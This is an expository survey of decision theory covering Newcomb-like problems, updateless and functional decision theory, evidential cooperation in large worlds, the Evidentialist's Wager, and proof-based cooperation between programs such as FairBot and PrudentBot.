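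The transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. The chooser can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it forecasts that she will leave the $1,000 in the first when she sees that both are full. If she does see both full, she should take everything under CDT and EDT, but leave the $1,000 under FDT and UDT. Many people would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes here. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be due to the framing, or to a feeling that refusing to pay the driver betrays someone who saved your life.

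The hitchhiker and the chooser have already received the benefits their policies were meant to bring. Nesov's woman has received nothing, so it is harder to accept that she should pay, although the calculation in advance is of the same kind.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls FDT's recommendation in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem "insane". He notes that a follower of CDT does better than a follower of FDT whether both see a million in the box or both see an empty one. FDT's defenders instead compare everyone who faces the predictor, and most of the two-boxers in that group find an empty box. Both comparisons are correct, so the dispute is about which one measures the quality of a decision.

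### The Bomb case

MacAskill gives what is probably the strongest counterexample to FDT. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and she will slowly burn to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict her choice, and put a bomb in the left box only if it forecast that she would take the right. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. In a note, it told her that it had forecast she would take the right box and had therefore put a bomb in the left. She is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and no predictor will ever affect her again.

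Under CDT and EDT, she pays $100 and lives. Under FDT, she takes the left box, because if her procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. FDT violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which he thinks any plausible theory must respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the one with the highest utility.

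FDT's answer comes from comparing the average costs of two policies. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. Taking the left box even when she sees a bomb costs her D/10²⁴ on average, and taking the right box costs her almost exactly $100. The left box is therefore the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶ dollars. People regularly accept risks of death far larger than 1 in 10²⁴ to save much less than $100.

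Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares the woman to a gambler who makes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and loses. The bet was still a good one. He thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that a theory should be judged by how agents do across that whole process. Someone who takes the left box will almost never see a bomb. But the woman can still save her life for $100, whereas the gambler has already lost his money. Demski would have to answer that her choice on seeing the bomb was part of the bet.

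*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by stressing that the agent and the predictor compute the same function. MacAskill grants this link when he explains why FDT recommends the left box, but he denies that it still matters once the agent has read the note.

Dai also replied that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated woman sees. If she sees no bomb, she takes the left box, and the predictor leaves it empty. A real woman who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and under UDT she should take the right box. If the simulated woman does see a bomb, the real one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. A purely selfish person would reason that taking the left box kills her if she is real, and that her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated, so she should take the right box. Dai concedes that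 UDT can't produce this answer. UDT assigns utilities to complete histories of the world, which contain no marker for "me", so an updateless agent has to care about her copies.

If the woman does care about the original, the causal argument from simulation supports either box, depending on what she expects. Suppose she expects anyone who reasons as she does to take the right box. The real woman then sees a bomb almost every time, as the simulated one does, so she is about equally likely to be either. Taking the left box therefore means an even chance of burning to death to save someone $100. Now suppose she expects them to take the left box. The real woman then hardly ever sees a bomb, so she is almost certainly simulated. If she took the right box, the predictor would plant a bomb in the left one, and the original would take the left box anyway.

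The predictor's extreme accuracy also matters. One commenter thought it more likely that the woman had been misinformed. Suppose her prior included a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor was a fraud who always plants a bomb. If D is the dollar value she places on not burning to death, the policy of taking the left box would then cost her about D/10⁶, which is less than $100 only if D is below $100 million. Under UDT, someone with a higher D should take the right box. This makes the theory less alarming in practice, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, who stipulates that she trusts the figure.

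### Good commitments or good acts

Much of this dispute would disappear if FDT were a theory of which commitments to make, and CDT a theory of how to act when no commitment applies. MacAskill favours a view like this, which he calls Global CDT and which evaluates acts, character traits and rules separately, each by its effects. On this view, a woman who expects to be stranded in deserts should become someone who pays drivers who rescue her, although paying is still the wrong act once she reaches the city. He compares this to chess, where checkmate defines winning but players do better if they follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early.

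Philosophers had discussed this long before FDT. David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that if it is rational to be disposed to keep agreements, it is also rational to keep them when the time comes. Parfit disagreed, because he thought it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Christopher Meacham later proposed that an agent should do whatever she would have bound herself to do, a view very close to UDT.

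In July 2026, a contributor to the forum LessWrong suggested calling the whole project "commitment theory". On this proposal, everyone should make one general commitment now, to act in every situation in the way it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment will pay the driver and Omega, and will take the box with the bomb, without having to believe that burning to death is a rational choice. The contributor compares making the commitment to deciding in the evening to get up early, and concedes that it is an empirical question whether a person could keep it in front of a real bomb.

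The commitment reading and UDT differ about someone who has made no prior commitment. The woman in Nesov's case learns of the game only after the coin has landed. Becoming someone who pays would then only lose her $100, so Global CDT gives her no reason to do it. UDT requires her to pay whether or not she has ever thought about such cases. If she did make the general commitment years ago, on both views we should expect her to pay, and the views differ only on whether to call the payment rational.

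Demski rejects the separation between commitments and acts. He thinks the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, which should consist of the best acts. CDT and EDT fail this test because each would recommend adopting a different procedure for many later problems.

### Which prior, and how far back

UDT tells the agent to use her prior, but her credences have changed over time, so it is unclear which ones count as her prior. One of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that a box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise contains Omega, who will play the usual game. Before the box opens, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

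Now the box opens and Omega steps out. If the woman uses the credences she had just before the coin toss, No-mega is irrelevant and she should pay. If she uses her credences from before the box opened, and p was one half, she should refuse. Some readers replied that the problem takes Omega's existence as given. Others answered that she has learned this too, and that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update on it. UDT's formula takes the prior as an input, so it can't determine which credences she should use.

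The problem becomes harder when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Omega could use the trillionth decimal digit of pi instead of a coin, and ask for $100 if the digit is even. An agent who doesn't know the digit would want to be someone who pays. To follow that policy, she has to keep treating the digit as undecided even after she has calculated it. But suppose Omega asks her for $100 because the third decimal digit is odd, and she has known since school that it is 1. Few people would pay in her place, although she once didn't know that digit either.

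Dai's 2009 proposal leaves this problem open by assuming that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies reasonable beliefs about what would follow from each output. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on extending UDT to mathematical uncertainty, describes a further difficulty for the predictor. To find out what an agent would do if a coin had landed the other way, Omega can run her program with a false report about the coin. If it gives her a false report about a digit, she may calculate the digit herself and notice the lie. Omega would then have to tamper with the part of her thinking that does the calculation, and Soto knows of no principled way to identify that part.

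In 2024 Soto argued that agents face a basic trade-off between learning and keeping to the plan that looked best beforehand. An agent who commits early benefits in cases such as counterfactual mugging, but she has to choose her plan while she is still ignorant. If she waits until she knows more, she will plan better but lose some of those benefits. Decision theories can fall anywhere between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and Soto found no neutral way to choose among them. He therefore thought it unlikely that most superintelligent AIs would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

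Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because learning, for her, just means responding to news as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted that such an agent can learn, but still expected her to do worse on average in complicated environments, because a prior formed early leaves out much of what she will encounter.

### Breaking ties

Even agents with the same prior may find several policies equally good, as the thousand agents with serial numbers do in the volunteer's dilemma. Each policy that names a single volunteer is worth about $999,000 per agent on average. Without serial numbers, the best policy would be for each agent to volunteer at random with a probability of about 0.7%. This is worth only about $992,000 per agent, because several agents usually volunteer and there is a small chance that nobody does.

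The agents can gain from being numbered only if they all break the tie in the same way, as loops emphasises. If agent 1 follows a rule that picks agent 1,000, and agent 1,000 follows a rule that picks agent 1, nobody volunteers. Two societies that discovered UDT independently might agree on every formula and still search their lists of policies in different orders.

The chosen volunteer loses $1 while 999 others become millionaires. She pays because she would have benefited if she had been someone else, which is why loops compares her to Nesov's woman. An agent who already knows that the rule will pick her has no selfish reason to adopt FDT, just as a follower of CDT has no reason to become an agent who pays after the coin has landed.

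Dai himself has become less confident in the theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that he is "really not sure" whether UDT is on the right track. One worry is that people seem to have *indexical* values, meaning they care about what happens to them and not only about how the world as a whole turns out. UDT avoids conflicts between an agent's earlier and later selves partly by assuming she has no such values. Dai also notes that UDT assumes an agent can read her own source code and treat her link to other agents as a well-defined mathematical problem, which humans can't do.

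Another of Dai's puzzles has a few CDT agents in a large population of UDT agents. The agents are paired at random for single prisoner's dilemmas, and none can tell which kind of partner it has. The UDT agents cooperate because most of their partners reason as they do. With the scores used for the distant copy, they get 3 from most games, while the CDT agents defect and get 5. A commenter argued that newer mathematical work on learning agents supports many of UDT's recommendations, even if every existing formal version of UDT is wrong. Dai, who had called most of the problems on his list "wide open", replied that he tends to be sceptical of new ideas. He was reluctant to let such early work make him much less worried that UDT had been a wrong turn.

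## Cooperation with many similar agents across a large universe

An agent has almost no reason to cooperate with a single stranger whose reasoning is only slightly similar to its own, but it may have a strong reason to cooperate with a very large number of such strangers. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each send in a C or a D without communicating. A C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and a D adds $5 to the sender's own. Sending a D therefore leaves a player $5 better off whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone sends a C and only $5 if everyone sends a D.

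Suppose that sending a C gives a player evidence about the others, without influencing them, and that this evidence raises her probability that each of them sends a C by d. By sending a C, she gives up $5 but can expect an extra 19 × 2 × d dollars from the others, so under EDT she should send it if d is above 5/38, or about 0.13. With a thousand other players, d only has to exceed 0.0025, and with a billion, 2.5 in a billion.

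Oesterheld thinks that this reasoning seldom matters on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. In one of his stories, a player is about to mail in her choice to cooperate when a postal worker, whose forecasts are nearly always right, tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so under EDT she defects too. If the postal worker tells everyone something similar, they all have the same reason to defect. We can't get such forecasts about agents in regions whose light can't reach us, so the distance that rules out promises and punishments also preserves the correlation between their choices and ours.

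### From a large universe to a reason to help strangers

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means promoting the values of distant agents because one's own choice to do so is evidence that similar agents do the same. It was earlier called "multiverse-wide superrationality", according to the *Overview* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation where some of the work on ECL took place.

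The argument starts from Oesterheld and Treutlein's hypothesis that a vast universe contains many agents who reason much as a given human does. It works even if such agents are a tiny minority. Suppose 99.99% of agents have never heard of ECL or reject it, and a billion remain. If one person's cooperation raises the probability that each of the billion cooperates by one percentage point, she should expect ten million more cooperators.

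Some of these agents must also want different things from her. A near-copy of someone who wants to reduce suffering is already trying to reduce suffering, so the two have little to trade. Oesterheld argues that almost any goal is compatible with almost any way of making decisions. EDT, for example, specifies how an agent should act on her values but not what those values should be.

The agents must also care about what happens outside their own region. Nobody on Earth can help a distant alien who only wants to eat ice cream. But if the alien wants less suffering or more art anywhere in the universe, people on Earth can give her some of what she wants, even though she will never find out.

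The last requirement is that agents gain by specialising. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about suffering, in a world with very little suffering left. She can raise her own utility by 1, or build a flourishing society of artists and scientists that raises the utility of agents with other values by 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of art, but also of wars and suffering animals, and he could relieve much of that suffering with little loss to his own goal. If both use their resources where they do the most good for anyone's values, both get more of what they want.

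Agents don't need to help the same agents who help them. If A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A, they all do better when each helps the next. But an agent can't exempt herself and still expect the others to cooperate. If a player named Dennis adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" because he would profit from it, he gets evidence that the other players are exempting themselves too, since they have the same reason to do so.

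### A worked example with two groups

Suppose there are two equally large groups, one that cares about suffering and one that cares about art. Each member can cooperate by giving up 1 unit of her own group's value to make 3 units of the other's. A member of the first group believes that her cooperating raises the probability that others cooperate, by d₁ for each other member of her own group and by d₂ for each member of the other group.

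If there are N others in each group, her cooperation goes with a loss of 1 + d₁N units of what she values, because the people who share her values also give some of it up. It goes with a gain of 3d₂N units from the other group. When N is large, her own unit hardly matters, and cooperating pays if 3d₂ is greater than d₁, or in other words if d₂ is more than a third of d₁. With a million others in each group, the figures look like this:

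| d₁ (own group) | d₂ (other group) | Units lost | Units gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 2,001 | 3,000 | +999 |
| 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 21 | 30 | +9 |
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | 2,001 | 1,500 | −501 |

Dividing both correlations by a hundred still leaves a gain, though a smaller one, because the population is so large. Halving only d₂, however, produces a loss. The case for ECL therefore depends much less on how strong the correlations are than on how her correlation with agents who share her values compares to her correlation with those who don't.

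When groups differ in size, they may need different terms for both to benefit. Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second, and d₂ is half of d₁ for both. For every unit the smaller group expects to give up, the larger group expects to give up 2 and receive only 1.5, so it should refuse. But if each member of the larger group gives up half a unit, both groups expect to receive 1.5 units for every unit they lose, and both should accept.

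That deal works only if giving half a unit in one group is evidence that members of the other group give a whole one. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* handles this by defining actions broadly, so that thinking a certain thought or deciding by a certain algorithm counts as an action. Two agents in very different situations can both become more inclined to promote values other than their own, even if what they then do has little in common. Finnveden uses this to derive a formula for when two groups can make a mutually beneficial deal.

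### Agreeing on terms without negotiating

Oesterheld uses an example about sharing cake to illustrate the general problem. Three players can't communicate but can send each other pieces of cake. The first owns one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second owns three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. The third owns one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. They would all be better off if the first had one strawberry and two vanilla, the second one strawberry, and the third two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone, and the rules of the game don't determine which one the players should aim for.

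Oesterheld argues that the agents should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. He argues against each agent giving extra weight to its own utilities, because agents who did so would miss some trades that benefit both sides. The weights are hard to choose, however. Suppose two agents are dividing a cake. Multiplying all of the second agent's utilities by 100 doesn't change its preferences, but maximising the unweighted sum would then give it the whole cake.

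Treutlein agrees that agents must maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to get all the available gains. But he argues against setting the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, since some agents might then do worse than without a deal. He proposes the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. Rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change this solution. Treutlein thinks it could serve as a *Schelling point*, an option that people who can't communicate expect each other to choose.

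His model is a *Bayesian game*, in which players are uncertain about each other's values and options. Each player has a type t, consisting of her values and her circumstances. If there are n players, her expected utility is

EU(t) = u(t → t) + (n − 1) Σ P(t′ | t) · u(t′ → t),

where the sum runs over all types t′, P(t′ | t) is her credence that any given other player has type t′, and u(t′ → t) is how much a player of type t′ contributes to her values. The first term is what she does for herself, and when n is enormous it is negligible. The formula assumes that contributions from different places simply add up. They do for someone who wants as much happiness as possible in total, but not for someone who cares about the average.

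In the example with two groups, cooperating is better for her if three times her credence that another player belongs to the other group is greater than her credence that he belongs to her own, so her credence in the other group must be more than a quarter. Treutlein argues that these same credences can also reflect doubts about whether other agents reason similarly. The condition then matches the earlier one, because d₂ is more than a third of d₁ exactly when it is more than a quarter of d₁ + d₂.

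Treutlein also examines how the gains shrink as agents become less confident that the other type exists. Suppose that two types have equal resources and that the value of spending on either goal grows with the square root of the amount. If each player has credence 0.5 that another player has the other type, the bargaining solution has each type spend half its resources on the other's goal, and both gain about 41%. At a credence of 0.25, each spends only a tenth on the other's goal and gains about 5%. At 0.1, the gain is about 0.6%. The gain falls roughly with the square of the credence because each side gives less and expects less in return. It falls more slowly if the value of spending is logarithmic, because the returns to spending on one's own goal then diminish faster.

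To allow for correlated choices, Treutlein borrows the notion of a *dependency equilibrium* from Spohn. In such an equilibrium, players share a belief about how their actions are correlated, and every action a player might take has an expected utility, conditional on taking it, at least as high as that of any alternative. Cooperation by both sides in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein proves that the same is true of any outcome that leaves some players better off, and none worse off, than if everyone pursued her own values. The beliefs that ECL requires are therefore coherent, but so are the beliefs behind many other deals, and the proof gives no reason to expect distant agents to hold any particular set of them.

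Even the Nash solution can be unstable, since some players may do better by leaving the general compromise and making a smaller one among themselves. If those left out go back to pursuing their own values, in some cases no compromise is stable, because two players who cooperate can make a third worse off. Treutlein adds that the bargaining solution depends on what agents would do without a deal, which is unclear for agents who never negotiate.

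### Whether similar agents share one's values

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we should plausibly expect agents to correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If d₁ is 0.002 in the example but d₂ is only 0.0002, cooperating is associated with a loss of 2,001 units and a gain of 600. A larger universe doesn't help, because it multiplies both figures. Cooperation would be worthwhile only if each unit given up produced more than 10 units for the other group.

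Jim Buhler defends a similar view in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, which he wrote in 2023 and may not reflect all his current views. He thinks two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process evidence in compatible ways and have seen compatible evidence. He doubts that even the same person on two different days always meets these conditions, since her mood, or who presents an argument to her, might change her mind. Animals that look and behave alike usually do so because they share an ancestor, and only occasionally because separate lineages converged. Buhler expects the same of decisions, so most agents whose choices are linked to a person's would resemble her because they have similar origins, and would probably share her values too.

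Some linked agents might still have different values from hers, but Buhler doubts that she could work out what those values are. Only a few unusual histories would lead someone with different values to the same decision, so she can't assume that such agents are typical of cooperators. If she guesses wrong about what they want, she gives up something she values and her partners get nothing.

Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, who wrote an introduction to ECL and replies to common objections, accept that the ratio of the two correlations is decisive and highly contested. Nguyen thinks it is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. They are optimistic mainly because agents can make one abstract choice about whether to commit to benefiting the values of everyone who practises ECL. Agents with any values can face that choice and consider the same arguments for committing. One reader called this a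 "huge crux" and was not convinced.

According to a principle from Oesterheld, if someone acts only for a particular reason, her act is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. So if a woman cooperates purely because the argument for ECL persuades her, her choice is evidence about everyone who weighs that argument, whatever they value. But if she already accepts the argument and is unsure only whether she will bother to act on it, her decision depends on her temperament. It is then evidence mostly about agents with the same temperament, who are more likely to share her values. Nguyen and Aldred's reply works when she is unsure whether the argument will persuade her, but real deliberation probably involves both kinds of uncertainty.

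Finnveden gives a rough estimate for people on Earth who disagree about whether to focus on creating good futures or preventing terrible ones. He guesses that his choices provide at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his own. A figure of 10% is well below the one-third threshold in the example, but it would be enough for trades in which each unit given up produces 100 units.

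Correlations might also be negative, so that others are less likely to cooperate if one agent does. Oesterheld finds this implausible as a general pattern. Someone who learns that a randomly chosen agent cooperates should usually raise her estimate of how many agents do. Also, not every pair of agents in a large group can be strongly negatively correlated, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

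### Correlations that nobody can check

The numbers d₁ and d₂ are differences between what an agent expects others to do if she cooperates and what she expects them to do if she doesn't. She will take only one of these options, and Soto argues that her predictions about the other are never tested. Two agents could then, in his view, agree about all of mathematics and physics and still disagree permanently about how their choices are linked, which is why he calls such correlations subjective.

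In his example, Alice considers making a commitment, hoping it will lead to cooperation with Bob. She studies his program, concludes that he would respond badly, and drops the idea. Bob studies his own likely response and concludes that he would have reciprocated. They fail to cooperate, but neither made a prediction that turned out false, so neither has grounds to reason differently next time.

Soto is still mildly optimistic. He expects that very capable agents would mostly settle on similar ways of thinking about such questions, because similar methods work well on questions with checkable answers. He sees about a 20% chance that such disagreements prevent distant superintelligences from coordinating, assuming that coordinating is all they want to do. His argument is more worrying for humans trying to decide whether d₂ is a third or a tenth of d₁, since we have no comparable methods yet.

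Agents might also fail to agree on which acts count as cooperating. Nguyen and Aldred think this lowers the expected value of ECL, but probably not by enough to make it irrelevant. Someone might also fear that her choices could have strange and unpredictable links to distant events. They reply that those links would exist whether or not she practised ECL.

They also deny that tiny correlations make ECL a gamble on a minuscule chance of an enormous prize. If each of a billion agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being linked to her, she can be almost certain that about a million are. This reply depends on the chances being largely independent. If either all of the agents are linked to her or none are, she is betting on a one-in-a-thousand chance.

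### The Evidentialist's Wager

Under CDT, ECL gives an agent no reason to act, since she can't affect distant regions. But in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that even an altruist who is nearly sure of CDT should often act as EDT recommends.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and each dose saves one life. The transparent box has one dose, and the opaque box has ten if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that the chooser would take it alone. EDT values taking one box at 9.9 lives and taking both at 1.1, so it favours one box by 8.8 lives. CDT favours taking both by one life. Suppose the chooser gives EDT a credence of 1% and CDT 99%, and weights the two differences by these credences. Taking one box then scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and taking both scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she should take both.

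Now suppose that 1,025 other people face the same problem, and that her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by one percentage point. Under EDT, their choices add 1,025 × 0.01 × 8.8, or about 90 lives, to what is at stake, for a total of 99. The stakes for CDT don't change, because her choice has no effect on the others. Since 1% of 99 is 0.99, the scores are equal, and with any more correlated people she should take one box. MacAskill and colleagues think that there could easily be more than 1,025 such people in the future of the Earth alone, and that the same argument supports FDT against CDT.

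The wager assumes that an agent should hedge between decision theories, giving more weight to a theory when more is at stake according to it. If the opaque box might hold a million doses and the transparent one holds only a stick of gum, most people would leave the gum. If the transparent box also holds a million doses, and leaving it behind gains only a stick of gum if the predictor is right, most would take both. EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases and CDT recommends two-boxing in both, so neither theory alone matches these reactions. MacAskill and colleagues also point out that it would seem reckless not to pay $5 for a book that proved which theory was correct before choosing, even though buying it is a waste of $5 according to each theory.

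"The Evidentialist's Wager" acknowledges that hedging leads to a regress, because an agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct should presumably also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and so on. Someone might also object that measuring both theories' stakes in the same units biases the comparison. The paper replies that the theories disagree about probabilities, not about how good it is to save a life. It also describes a case where hedging favours CDT. A woman chooses between boxes of money for charity while her evil twin makes the same choice for a cause that undoes the charity's work, but the twin's boxes hold half as much money. If the twins always choose alike, the woman's choice matters half as much under EDT as it would without the twin, and just as much under CDT.

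Soto turned this case into an objection. If a woman has no idea whether the agents linked to her mostly want what she wants or mostly want the opposite, their choices might cancel out in her calculation and leave EDT's stakes no larger than before. One reader replied that she knows of one agent with her values and way of reasoning, herself, and that people who decide alike probably tend to have similar values. Such a tendency would strengthen the wager, but it is also DiGiovanni's reason for doubting ECL. Someone who accepts that the tendency exists has more reason to take one box in the medical case and less reason to spend resources on what strangers value.

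The wager also applies to ECL when d₂ is high enough. In the first row of the table, cooperating gains 999 units under EDT and loses 1 unit under CDT, so a credence in EDT above one in a thousand is enough to justify cooperating. In the last row, cooperating is the worse choice under both theories, so hedging between them makes no difference.

### Infinitely many choices

If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many exact copies of the woman choosing between the boxes of medicine. The wager's calculation then fails, even though the extra copies may seem to strengthen it. The copies save infinitely many lives in total whether they all take one box or all take both. In standard arithmetic the two totals are the same size, so even EDT no longer gives her a reason to prefer one box.

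MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that restores the difference. The woman imagines ever larger regions centred on herself. One act is better than another if, beyond some size, every region has a higher expected value given the first act. Any region large enough to include many of her copies contains more saved lives if they all take one box. As the regions grow, the stakes under EDT grow without limit, while the stakes under CDT stay at one life. Any credence in EDT above zero then makes taking one box the better choice.

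Some people will see that as a reason to reject the argument. Nguyen and Aldred say they would be uncomfortable betting on a view they found absurd just because they would have more influence if it were true, although they don't think anyone should be confident enough in CDT for this to apply. The rule about growing regions also has a serious drawback. Because it compares what happens at each place rather than to each person, it conflicts with the *Pareto* principle, on which a world is better than another with the same people if some are better off and none are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues note that other ways of handling infinite value also support the wager, but that every known approach has grave problems.

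The example with two groups has the same difficulty, since both the gain and the loss become infinite. If the two groups are equally common in all sufficiently large regions, the woman can still compare 3d₂ with d₁. The unit she gives up herself then makes no difference, but the correlation objection is as strong as in a finite universe.

### What would change in practice

Oesterheld concedes that nobody knows enough about distant values for ECL to settle questions such as whether to legalise marijuana. He recommends broader aims, including moral reflection, tolerance of different values and ordinary cooperation on Earth. Finnveden gives a more detailed list for people who care about what happens throughout the universe, and calls it speculative.

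He thinks the way future decision-makers, human or AI, handle ECL matters most. They will know more than we do about what other civilisations might value, and may be deciding what to do with large parts of space. For now, he suggests that people put somewhat less effort into contests between different universe-wide values. ECL also makes human extinction from causes other than AI slightly less bad, since aliens might settle some of the space that humans would have used, but he doubts that this would halve the importance of preventing such extinction. He estimates that work on making misaligned AI treat alien civilisations better could become 1.5 to 10 times as valuable because of ECL.

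Finnveden also suggests giving more weight to values that are common across the universe. Many kinds of agents might want to prevent suffering, but far fewer share any one detailed picture of a good future. He calculates that if ten times as many agents share someone's view of suffering as share her view of a good future, but correlate with her half as much on average, reducing suffering becomes five times as valuable to her as before. If they correlate with her only a tenth as much, the advantage disappears.

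## Two programs that can read each other's code

The correlations behind ECL are hard to assess because distant agents can't examine each other. Computer programs, however, can sometimes read each other's source code. Each then has all the information it needs to predict the other, but the prediction looks circular. What the first program does depends on what it predicts the second will do, which depends on what the second predicts the first will do, and so on.

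Suppose two people each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, with the same scores as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other). Each program receives the other's code and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs in which neither person could raise her score by changing only her own program.

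Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium, but so are two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots score 3 each, while a player who switches to a different program scores at most 1, because the other player's CliqueBot then defects. This argument doesn't depend on EDT or FDT, because the code a person submits has an ordinary causal effect on what the other program does.

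CliqueBot avoids the circle by never predicting anything, but this makes it fragile. If one person adds a comment to her code, or writes the same program in another language, the two CliqueBots defect against each other. She could add a list of approved variants, but then a human has to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

### Cooperating on proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. It could run the other's code and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use proofs instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.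 Any program can be written as a number, so claims about what a program outputs can be written as claims about numbers.

As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they play each other. Each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens. None of them gave the right answer with a valid argument at first, and neither had he.

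In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that anyone who can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" in arithmetic can also prove X, which is the result that matters for FairBot. It follows that arithmetic can't prove every statement of this form, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. For example, a proof of "if there is a proof that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" would lead to a proof that 1 = 2.

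Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof that two FairBots cooperate to Vladimir Slepnev. It goes as follows.

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if there is a proof of B, then A is true. Both facts follow from reading the code.
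3. A proof of "A and B" can easily be turned into a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Therefore, if there is a proof of "A and B", then A and B are both true. Steps 2 and 3 use only arithmetic, so this conditional is provable too.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each FairBot finds the part it needs, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem lets the proof use a single sentence that refers to itself instead of an endless series of claims that one program proves that the other proves something. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe the sentence as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". Suppose that the sentence has a proof. A proof can be checked mechanically, so there is also a proof that the sentence has a proof. Together these prove that the agents will cooperate, and once the agents find this out,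 they do. So if the sentence has a proof, the agents cooperate. This is what the sentence claims, so we have proved the sentence, and the agents cooperate.

The result depends on what the programs search for. Critch and colleagues also consider FairBot's mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. The same theorem shows that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because a proof that the other will defect makes each one defect. This happens even though CUPOD seems nicer than FairBot, since it cooperates by default and never exploits another program.

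Critch argues that two FairBots in separate rooms challenge CDT much as the distant copies do, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A follower of CDT can accept this and still say that only the programmer made a real choice, and that this choice of code did affect the other program.

FairBot is much less fragile than CliqueBot. Two versions can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different axioms, as long as the axioms have enough in common for the argument above to work. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects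 against programs that always cooperate.

PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for its second proof. Proving that FairBot defects against a constant defector requires showing that FairBot's search fails, which means that arithmetic contains no proof that the constant defector cooperates. This requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel showed can't be proved within arithmetic if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore adds the consistency of arithmetic as an axiom. If it used ordinary arithmetic for both proofs, it could no longer cooperate with itself.

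### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described might search forever. Critch limits it to proofs of at most k characters and has it defect if it finds none. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches and shows that two of these FairBots cooperate whenever k is large enough. Roughly, a single proof of fixed length covers every large k. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits, so the result eventually fits within the limit. The programs can also have different limits and different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other does.

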